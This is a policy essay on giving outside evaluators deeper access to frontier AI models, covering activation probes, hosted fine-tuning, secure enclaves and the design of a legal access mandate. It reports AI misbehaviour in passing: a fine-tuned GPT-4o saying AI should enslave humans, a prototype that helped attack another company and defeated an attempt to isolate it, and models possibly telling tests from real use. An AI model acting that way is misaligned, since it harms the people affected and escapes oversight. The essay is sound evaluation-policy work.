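Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can distinguish tests from real use. The evaluator sends 1,000 prompts from tests and 1,000 from ordinary work. The interface records the activations, trains a probe on half of them and tries it on the rest. If the probe is right about 50% of the time, it does no better than chance. If it is right 95% of the time, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. The evaluator would then have to rule out simpler explanations, such as the test prompts being longer.

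Only one number has to leave the developer's servers in this case. Returning the activations would let the evaluator explore more freely, but it would reveal more about the model's design. Charnock and colleagues point out that even output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. A developer could limit how much data each project takes out, record every request, and approve unfamiliar code before it runs.

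Requiring approval also slows research. An evaluator following up a surprising result may need to change the code twenty times in a day, and if each change took a day to review, that work would take a month. The developer could avoid this delay by approving a set of standard operations in advance and reviewing only code that goes beyond them.

Researchers can already study the internals of large models remotely when the weights are public. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research project, hosts such models and lets researchers read and change their activations through a tool called NNsight. Because these weights are already public, the project does not test how well such a system would protect a secret model. As of January 2026, there was no public record of outside evaluators having white-box access to a closed model. But developers' own researchers already study activations, so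 a developer could adapt its existing tools.

### Fine-tuning: the developer runs the training job

With hosted fine-tuning, the evaluator supplies the training examples, and the developer trains a separate copy of the model on its own servers. The evaluator can query that copy but never receives its weights.

OpenAI started offering fine-tuning commercially for GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, in August 2024. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used the service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none, and nobody could have discovered this effect of the training by querying it.

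A commercial fine-tuning service is less useful for dangerous-capability tests because the company screens training data for harmful content. The screening would probably reject the data an evaluator would use to train away a model's refusals. A service for evaluators would need to permit such data and control who can use the resulting model.

Hosting removes some of the danger that led Hurel and colleagues to give this kind of access such a high risk rating. The evaluator changes a temporary copy, so a bad result does not reach the public. But the copy may be more dangerous than the original because it may no longer refuse harmful requests. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolating fine-tuning from other systems. The developer should also restrict the copy to named users for a fixed period.

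### A hosted fine-tuning study from request to deletion

Suppose a study uses only the safeguards described so far. An evaluator asks a frontier model 200 expert questions about a dangerous subject. The model refuses 188 and answers seven correctly. To find out whether the model could answer the questions it refused, the evaluator asks the developer to fine-tune a copy on 500 examples in which the model answers instead of refusing.

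| Step | What the evaluator does and sees | What the developer does and sees |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Request** | States the research question, the type of training data and the names of two testers | A liaison and a security reviewer read the request, but not the 200 questions |
| **2. Approval** | Receives a written decision and any conditions | The security reviewer records the reasons |
| **3. Training data** | Uploads the 500 examples | Two named reviewers read the examples; other staff cannot |
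| **4. Training** | Sees measures of progress, but not the weights | Engineers see the job's settings and computing use, and store the new weights separately |
| **5. Testing** | The two testers send the 200 questions and read the answers on a locked-down computer | Staff see how many queries the testers send; the contract bars them from reading the questions or answers except in an emergency |
| **6. Results** | Takes away the scores and refusal counts | The security reviewer sees everything that leaves and may remove dangerous details |
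| **7. Deletion** | Receives a signed record of what the developer deleted | Deletes the new weights, questions and answers, closes the accounts and keeps the access records |

If the new copy refuses only three questions and answers 141 correctly, the refusals were hiding a lot of knowledge. If it refuses three but answers only 20 correctly, that is better evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, although longer training might have drawn out more. If it still refuses 150, the fine-tuning hasn't worked and the study provides little evidence of whether the model has the knowledge.

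The study needs little computing power, because 500 examples is very little training for a large model. The main demand on the developer is staff time for the reviews in steps 2, 3 and 6. If those reviews are slow, a job that runs in an afternoon could take a month to complete.

The evaluator's questions are least private in step 5, when they pass through the developer's computers and only a contract stops staff from reading them or adding them to future training data. The evaluator also can't verify that the developer deletes the questions in step 7. The developer has less reason of its own to delete useful test questions than to delete a dangerous copy of its model.

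Deletion also makes the result harder to check. The developer could keep the 500 examples and the training settings in a sealed file, so a second evaluator could recreate the copy if someone disputed the findings. This would be safer than keeping the copy.

### Weights: on-site work and secure enclaves

Some research needs broader use of the weights than an interface allows. Evaluators can do this work at the developer's offices, where they can use the developer's tools and ask its staff for help while the weights stay on the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use for such visits, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and escorts.

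On-site work prevents evaluators from taking files but not from remembering what they contain, so evaluators need their own rules for handling what they learn. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels and restricts details of nonpublic models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

The METR and Redwood projects at Anthropic and OpenAI show that frontier developers can host outsiders, although the published accounts concern code, records and monitoring systems more than direct work on weights. Travel, supervision and secure equipment make the method expensive. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside review will require simpler procedures and technical systems that can handle many projects.

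On-site work also exposes the evaluator's tests to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that developers need to protect their models and evaluators need to protect their test questions, since a model trained on the questions may get a misleadingly good score.

A secure enclave, a sealed environment on a computer, is designed to protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. The computer's chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the company that owns the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside the enclave, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint before sending anything, so they know which program will handle their data. They still have to trust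 the chip manufacturer, and the approved software must not contain a flaw that lets data out.

The first pilot, in 2024, involved Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. In place of real secrets, it used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time. People spent most of the rest reviewing and approving the work.

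Google DeepMind announced a more realistic pilot on 27 August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights are secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran a separate test of harmful content relevant to Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

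*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details but no safety scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. It puts the computing overhead at under 5%, citing the chip maker NVIDIA. As in 2024, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

The protection also had gaps. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google also supplied the cloud computers and the service that verified the enclave, so an evaluator would still have had to trust Google to some extent. The guarantee would be stronger if a cloud company with no stake in the model supplied the computers and a separate service verified the enclave.

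Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, ran on a single NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would need 1,000 gigabytes, or at least 13 such chips, before counting the memory it uses while running. Trask and colleagues plan to link many protected chips, but the paper on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

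The evaluators in the Gemini pilot sent questions and read answers, as they could have done through an ordinary API, but the pilot kept their questions secret. An enclave could also run fine-tuning or tests on activations, but each side would have to ensure that the other's code could not leak its secrets. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that meet both sides' security needs, to inform voluntary standards.

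For now, a developer could reasonably use on-site work for the deepest tests of its largest models and enclaves for confidential questions to smaller ones. Waiting until enclaves can hold the largest models before allowing any deep access would be harder to justify, because on-site work is already possible.

### Telling a security limit from a pretext

A developer can cite security to block an evaluation it expects to go badly, much as banks could cite fraud to justify unnecessary login screens. Four checks can help distinguish a necessary limit from a pretext:

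1. **Specific risk.** The developer names what could go wrong, who could cause it and which part of the request creates the danger. "Fine-tuning could expose our intellectual property" is too vague. "The evaluator would be able to download a copy with no refusals" is specific, and suggests a remedy.
2. **Least restrictive measure.** The developer uses the mildest limit that adequately deals with that risk. If the danger is that someone might download the copy, the developer can host it instead of refusing the study.
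3. **Written reason.** The developer records its decision and the alternatives it considered. If the full reason would help an attacker, the evaluator gets an outline and the reviewer gets the rest.
4. **Independent review.** Someone with technical knowledge, and no stake in the developer or the evaluator, can see the confidential reasons and change the decision.

OpenAI's limit of thirty quotations does poorly on the second check. Some passages of raw reasoning may well have revealed trade secrets, but a numerical cap does not separate these from harmless ones. OpenAI could have reviewed each of the 100 or so passages and withheld only the sensitive ones. The limit did modest damage, since the investigators could paraphrase.

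Voluntary arrangements often fail the third check. In its assessment of four developers in early 2026, METR let companies withdraw silently at any point before they approved the use of their private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then left, or why. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. An evaluator in that position is poorly placed to act as the reviewer.

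OpenAI's decision to lock away the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack is a harder case. The risk was specific, because the model had just helped break into another company. A less restrictive option might have been to run a few tests on a computer with no network connection. But the model had already defeated one attempt to isolate it, and tests without a network might have been too unrealistic to explain the attack. An independent reviewer could have examined OpenAI's containment plans and decided whether the tests were worth the risk.

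## What would a workable access mandate contain?

A workable mandate would list the models, tools and records that evaluators can use, let a public body decide who qualifies, set deadlines for providing access, and make the quality of that access public. Current US commitments leave most of this to the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary White House accord. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

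No legislature has yet tried a mandate this complete for AI, so specific figures, such as a 20-day minimum for testing, are starting points for debate.

### Which developers and models to cover

PSD2 limited access to accounts that met the legal definition of a payment account, which excluded savings accounts that customers wanted to see. A threshold based only on training compute could similarly exclude models that evaluators want to test, because developers can now reach the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

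A law could instead cover any developer that has trained a model above a compute threshold, spends more than a set amount on AI, or has a model that a regulator has designated after publishing evidence of the model's capabilities. The duties would then apply to the developer's most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how much compute they used or whether the public can use them. Unlike the FRONTIER Act's review duties, they would also apply to a developer that spends heavily on AI but has no revenue.

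Developers could fairly object that they cannot predict designation before they train a model. The spending test reduces this problem, since a company knows its own budget. A developer covered only by designation could get 60 days' notice and a right of appeal.

A mandate should place lighter duties on developers of models with public weights. Anyone with enough computing power can already fine-tune these models and read their activations, so evaluators mainly need the developer's test records and information about training.

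### What evaluators could ask for

PSD2's general wording led to years of argument over details, while Australia's list left out products until the rules were amended. An AI law could combine a list with a route for unusual requests. The list would specify the depth of access for each item, because "access to the model" could mean anything from a chat window to the weights.

| | Every accredited evaluator gets | Available for a stated research reason |
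|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The version due for release or wide internal use, with and without safeguards, plus its raw reasoning | Earlier versions and research prototypes |
| **Internals** | Output probabilities | Activations and gradients, through hosted tools or on site |
| **Fine-tuning** | Hosted training on the evaluator's own data | Custom training objectives |
| **Logs** | Full transcripts of the developer's safety tests | Random samples of real use, in a secure reading room |
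| **Staff** | Written answers to questions | Private interviews |

A developer would have to answer any other request by a deadline and give reasons for a refusal.

The EU has considered something similar for the Commission's own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, welcomed draft rules that explicitly covered model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a developer gives its employees, arguing that this would reduce the risk of long legal disputes over the Commission's powers. Private evaluators need that certainty even more, because few could afford such a dispute.

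The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, takes the opposite approach. It says developers may engage outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is sensible for some work, since fine-tuning a minor update may reveal nothing new. But a developer with sole control over depth can offer the least access when it expects a bad result. The law could instead let the evaluator waive access it doesn't need.

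### Who accredits the evaluators

PSD2 relied on public licences, whereas the US rule left banks some power to vet possible competitors. AI developers have more power than those banks would have had. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce gives the terms of a six-week project it planned to start in early December 2026. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

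Under a mandate, a public body could accredit evaluators based on their skill, security and independence. A developer could still object to a particular person, but it would have to give that body a specific security reason.

The EU's AI Office has begun to work on criteria for external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and their freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal in July 2026. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, recommends that professional associations vet applicants, publish member lists, investigate complaints and remove members when necessary. According to interface, a think tank, a trusted, accredited network would make developers more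 comfortable sharing information.

Independence is harder to define than skill. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations, includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer on simultaneous employment was "No". By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

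Competitors' investments can matter too. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as an assessor in 2026. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but readers of Goodfire's findings should know whether Anthropic still owns a stake.

An accreditor could require evaluators' staff to disclose relevant interests from the past four years. It could also bar them from evaluating a company that had employed them in the past year or was discussing a job with them. Disclosure alone would exclude nobody, and a former OpenAI employee with no remaining shares could still evaluate another company. That is one response to evaluators who might say the field is too small to lose these people.

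Evaluators would also need liability insurance, as third parties do under PSD2. Insurance can cover the cost of an ordinary data leak, but probably not the harm from a leak of a dangerous model's weights. The law should therefore require those weights to stay on the developer's systems instead of relying on compensation.

### Access and legal protection for independent researchers

Many independent researchers could not afford a full licence. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a better model, because a regulator approves researchers for a particular study. An AI law could let any researcher register for higher query limits to test public models. Researchers from universities and nonprofits could also apply to the regulator for private material, such as a sample of logs.

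The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, supports keeping this separate route. It says evaluators working inside companies should complement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers.

Researchers also need protection from the companies they study. NTIA lists liability for copyright or contract violations among the main risks of outside access. US law generally prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and *FLARE-AI* notes that official exemptions give research only limited protection. Even a broad copyright exemption would not stop a developer from closing a researcher's account for violating the terms of service.

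A safe harbour would therefore have to restrict both lawsuits and account suspensions. It could protect anyone who:

- tests through accounts they have permission to use;
- avoids harming other people or their systems;
- deletes private data they find by accident;
- reports dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing details.

Developers worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Protection should therefore depend on a person's conduct. The artist who found Midjourney's plagiarism problem could qualify without belonging to an institution, but credentials would not protect someone who used a model to break into a stranger's website. In an emergency, a developer could still suspend an account immediately if a member of staff reviewed the case within five working days.

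### A small standards body with clear oversight

Britain's open banking body cost far more than planned, and nobody had clear responsibility for overseeing it. An AI standards body could be much smaller because it would serve fewer outsiders. It would create common request forms, model version labels, and a transcript format, and define standard operations such as hosted fine-tuning.

The regulator would appoint the body's chair and an independent majority of its board. Developers, evaluators and independent researchers would each have seats, but none of them could control it. The people managing the body would not also police developers, because combining those jobs caused trouble in the UK. A levy on developers would fund the body, and the regulator would have to review its budget, scope and governance every two years.

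Baker found that the British body also began without a clear process for deciding its future. An AI statute could avoid this by stating when the body it creates must close and who could extend that deadline.

Developers might argue that any technical format will soon be outdated. The body could let them use a different format if evaluators agreed that it worked as well. Smaller evaluators would benefit from a default format because they have less power to negotiate their own arrangements.

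### Banned obstacles and parity with the developer's testers

European banks spent months disputing what counted as an obstacle before the EBA's Opinion. An AI law could start with a list of practices that developers may not use without an approved security reason:

- setting query limits too low for the agreed tests;
- replacing a model during a test without notice;
- supplying transcripts that software cannot search;
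- withholding raw reasoning;
- demanding an evaluator's private test questions;
- blocking an unfavourable conclusion;
- refusing future access because of an earlier finding.

Keeping test questions private matters because a developer could otherwise train a model on them. SecureBio keeps one set of test tasks to itself and checks whether models perform differently on that set than on its other tasks. A developer that obtained the private set could make that check useless.

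The last item on the list addresses the pressure on evaluators to soften their findings so that they are invited back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent this. Banning developers from excluding evaluators over unfavorable findings would help, but a developer could always give another reason for not inviting them. Letting a neutral body choose the evaluator would be stronger protection.

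No list can cover every obstacle, so the law also needs a parity rule. The AI Evaluator Forum proposes access equivalent to that of "highly privileged employees", including the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. It makes exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's experience shows why a voluntary promise of parity may not be enough. On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access for outside evaluators. In November the company announced pilots with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they do not meet the pledge. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports similar criticism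 from many AI safety researchers.

The pilots are still substantial. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to parts of training and internal deployment. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits on its work.

Developers could object to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, because an evaluator may also work with their competitors. Parity should therefore cover only what the evaluator needs to answer an agreed question. The mandate also needs a fixed minimum access period, because if a developer gives its own testers three days, parity alone would give outsiders only three days too. Charnock and colleagues propose a minimum of twenty working days.

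### An illustration: 29% of the planned work

European banks published how often their interfaces were available, but those figures missed many of the problems that drove customers away. A better measure for AI access would be the share of an agreed evaluation that the evaluator could complete.

Suppose an evaluator plans 1,000 test runs a day for 20 working days. The developer gives it access for 12 days, the interface works 95% of the time, and rate limits allow only half the planned runs.

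| | Runs still possible | Runs lost | Clause that addresses the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original plan** | 20,000 | – | – |
| **12 days instead of 20** | 12,000 | 8,000 | Minimum testing time |
| **95% availability** | 11,400 | 600 | Fallback and replacement time |
| **Half the planned runs** | 5,700 | 5,700 | Parity and the ban on unjustified query limits |

The effective share of the planned work is 12/20 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.285, or about 29%. The chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs falls from about 86% to 43%.

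Improving availability would help the least, even though the availability figure would look the best in a public report. Perfect availability would raise the share only to 30%, compared with 47.5% from restoring the full 20 days and 57% from removing the rate limit.

The calculation assumes that every run is equally useful. If an evaluator did its most important tests first, 29% might be an underestimate of what it would learn, but it would have less time to investigate a surprising result.

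*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template for evaluators to publish the level of access, computing power, time and money they had, how they were chosen, and any conflicts of interest. Transluce has agreed to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. A law could require these disclosures, along with the effective share, for every mandatory evaluation.

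Developers might worry that evaluators would inflate their testing plans to make access look poor. To address this, evaluators could file their plans with the regulator before testing begins, and both sides could publish their own figures.

### A fallback when access fails

Since an ordinary AI account cannot serve as a fallback the way a bank's customer website did, an evaluator needs other remedies.

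The mandate could first require the developer to replace any lost testing time. If the developer's interface failed for more than two working days, it would have to let the evaluator use its internal tools on site. If on-site access failed too, the evaluator could issue a notice of inadequate access, which the developer would have to publish beside the model's safety report. A developer might consider the notice unfair after an accidental breakdown, so the notice could include the developer's explanation.

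### Deadlines, disputes and penalties

Slow answers weakened the European banking rules, since a third party could wait months to learn whether an obstacle was lawful. An AI evaluation may last only four weeks, so a mandate could give developers five working days to answer a routine request and ten to answer an unusual one. An independent technical adjudicator would settle disputes within another five working days, and time the evaluator spent waiting would not count toward the testing period.

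OpenAI's current process is less independent than an outside adjudicator would be. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is meant to be independent of management, but the final decision is still made within OpenAI's own structure. Developers would object to an outsider making quick decisions about security. The adjudicator could reduce the security risk by ordering safer access, such as work on site, instead of granting the original request.

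The mandate should also limit how long a developer can delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for instructions that would help someone defeat a safeguard, and the law could allow up to 90 days for these. A general conclusion about risk rarely needs more than two weeks for factual checks and redactions.

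Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The foundation's safety committee will get the full report. Under a mandate, the regulator would get it too.

Penalties must be large enough to make obstruction unprofitable, and Australia's open banking penalties probably were not. In the earlier example, a developer could avoid an expected cost of $50 million by refusing an evaluation, while 20 days of refusal would cost it at most $20 million under the FRONTIER Act. If the daily penalty were instead 3% of average daily turnover, as the European Commission proposed for payments, a developer with $36.5 billion in annual revenue would pay $3 million a day. Over 20 days it would pay $60 million, more than the $50 million it would avoid by refusing.

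But if the developer already suspected a fault and expected to avoid $400 million, fines would take more than 133 days to cancel out the gain from refusing access. Fines therefore need to be combined with public notices of inadequate access. Daily fines could start only if a developer disobeyed the adjudicator, which would protect developers that refuse in good faith.

### Who should pay?

Free access gave banks little reason to offer more than the law required, but JPMorgan's fees showed that charging for access could also create a barrier. AI developers could provide access, staff time and a fixed amount of computing power for free. Evaluators that needed more computing power could buy it at cost.

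The burden would be small for the largest companies. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing at API prices. Twenty-five projects of that size would cost $10 million, or 0.1% of the $10 billion in AI spending over three years that triggers the FRONTIER Act's verification duty. Staff time would be extra.

Paying the evaluators is a separate question:

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness |
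|---|---|---|
| **Fees from the developer** | Requires no new institution | The evaluator may fear losing its next contract |
| **Compulsory levy** | Steady funding that no single developer controls | Someone must collect and distribute it |
| **Public money** | No direct dependence on developers | A new government can cut the budget |
| **Clearinghouse with an opt-in fee** | Developers do not choose their auditors | Developers can stay out |

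*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help fund them through industry fees and assign them to audits. The federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so Congress needs to secure the agencies' role in overseeing private auditors. The clearinghouse would still depend on government oversight, and a hostile administration could neglect it much as the CFPB abandoned its own open banking rule.

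A pooled fund would be easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes independent management, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors contribute to the same fund. The AI Safety Fund is a precedent, since the independent Meridian Institute initially ran it. Assessors would need strong internal security and a record of testing AI systems for weaknesses.

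A compulsory levy combined with the federation's neutral assignment seems best for required evaluations. If covered developers spent $100 billion a year on AI, a 0.05% levy would raise $50 million. Public grants could support independent researchers and new evaluators, as interface recommends.

Changing who pays would not fully remove assessors' dependence on AI companies. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it still needs the company's agreement for the larger assessment the two hope to begin in 2027. If a neutral body assigned assessors, that dependence would be reduced because OpenAI would no longer choose which ones returned.

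### What makes an assessment useful

Evaluators with excellent access could still ask the wrong questions. CDT's warnings imply that a useful assessment system must examine the most consequential ways that risks arise, cover the harms that affect people most, and protect the public more than it protects AI companies.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools did not require audits for disability discrimination. According to a speaker in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), officials or supporters had explained that it would be too hard to measure. An AI mandate would make the same mistake if it limited evaluations to risks that already have convenient tests.

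The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that people disagree about the main risks and that it is hard to predict how people will use an AI system. The regulator could therefore set a few required questions and let evaluators add their own. To keep the mandate from mainly protecting companies, the law could specify that passing an evaluation does not shield a developer from lawsuits or enforcement.

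### A minimal mandate and a fuller one

A legislature could start with the clauses that are easiest to define:

| | Minimal version | Fuller version adds |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Developers above a spending threshold | Developers above a compute threshold or with a designated model |
| **Access** | 20 working days, a version without safeguards, raw reasoning and safety-test transcripts | Internals, hosted fine-tuning, logs of real use and staff interviews |
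| **Evaluators** | The developer chooses from a public register | A neutral body assigns the evaluator |
| **Quality** | Banned obstacles, published measures and replacement time | Parity, common formats and on-site fallback |
| **Funding** | Developer fees that do not depend on results | A levy and public grants |
| **Enforcement** | The regulator settles disputes and imposes daily fines | An independent adjudicator and fines based on turnover |
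| **Independent researchers** | A safe harbour for testing public models | Vetted access to private material |

The minimal version would not need a standards body. In the illustration, it would restore the eight missing days and could remove the unjustified query limit. Together, the missing days and the limit caused nearly all the lost work. But the minimal version would not let an evaluator fine-tune a model to find out whether its refusals masked a dangerous capability.

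The fuller version could begin two years later for the largest developers. The statute itself should set that date and specify the main access rights. Otherwise, a new regulator could leave the fuller version unfinished, or companies could use the two years to block it.

### Objections to a mandate

**Standards may be premature.** Evaluation is a young science, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's methods and independence. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of government institutes only in July, when the network was still discussing how to evaluate AI agents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (lead writer Scott Singer) describes how lawmakers may entrench bad policies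 by acting early but leave society exposed to serious risks by waiting.

The minimal version handles this well because it standardises access rather than the method for judging a model. A rule giving evaluators 20 days and searchable transcripts should stay useful even if their tests change completely. The fuller version is riskier, especially in its technical formats, and needs the two-year reviews to correct mistakes.

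**Large auditors may capture the system.** Commercial auditors are already asking for rules on who may audit AI companies. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), who runs an assessment firm, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. Both commentators could gain from expensive requirements that their companies already meet.

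Small research groups could lose out under either version. Accreditation by type of work would help, because a team that tests chatbots for flattery does not need the security required to examine model weights. Shared secure facilities would reduce costs further. In the fuller version, the clearinghouse could limit each evaluator to, say, a third of all assignments. The minimal version would protect small groups less, because developers could keep choosing the same large or friendly firm.

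Specialist nonprofits also face distrust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. Disclosing funders and using a mix of evaluators would be a better response than excluding everyone connected to the movement.

**There may be too few qualified evaluators.** Six people from Apollo worked at OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months. If ten developers each needed two evaluations of that size a year, the work would take 480 person-months, or 40 people working full time. That is a small number of people, but they would need rare skills, and many of the best candidates could earn more at the companies they evaluate.

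The minimal version needs fewer specialists because it leaves out the deepest work. The fuller version could reserve deep evaluations for large gains in capability and require more of them as grants brought more people into the field. If the regulator found no qualified evaluator available, it could postpone the duty for a fixed period. The developer should not make that decision, because it could reject every candidate and then claim a shortage.

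**Releases may take longer.** Twenty working days is about four weeks, which matters when companies release models often. Starting on a near-final model would save some of that time. Under either version of the mandate, the developer would have to provide access in time and, if it released the model early, publish how much of the planned work remained. It would not have to wait for the evaluator's report.

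Testing would probably still cause some delay, particularly for small changes that a company could otherwise release within days. The law could allow minor updates and urgent security fixes to be tested after release. For a model with much greater capabilities, better evidence seems worth a few weeks of delay.

**Developers may move elsewhere.** An AI company can train a model in one country and sell access in another, while a bank cannot easily move its business away from its customers. Both versions should therefore cover any company that offers its models in the jurisdiction, wherever it trains them. *Trust but Verify* notes that California's law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so leaving one state would not necessarily let a company avoid such rules.

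A small country would have less influence, because a developer could withhold its model there. Governments could spare developers a separate test in every market by accepting one another's accredited evaluations. If a company develops and uses a model only in another country, neither version of the mandate could reach it without cooperation from that country's government.
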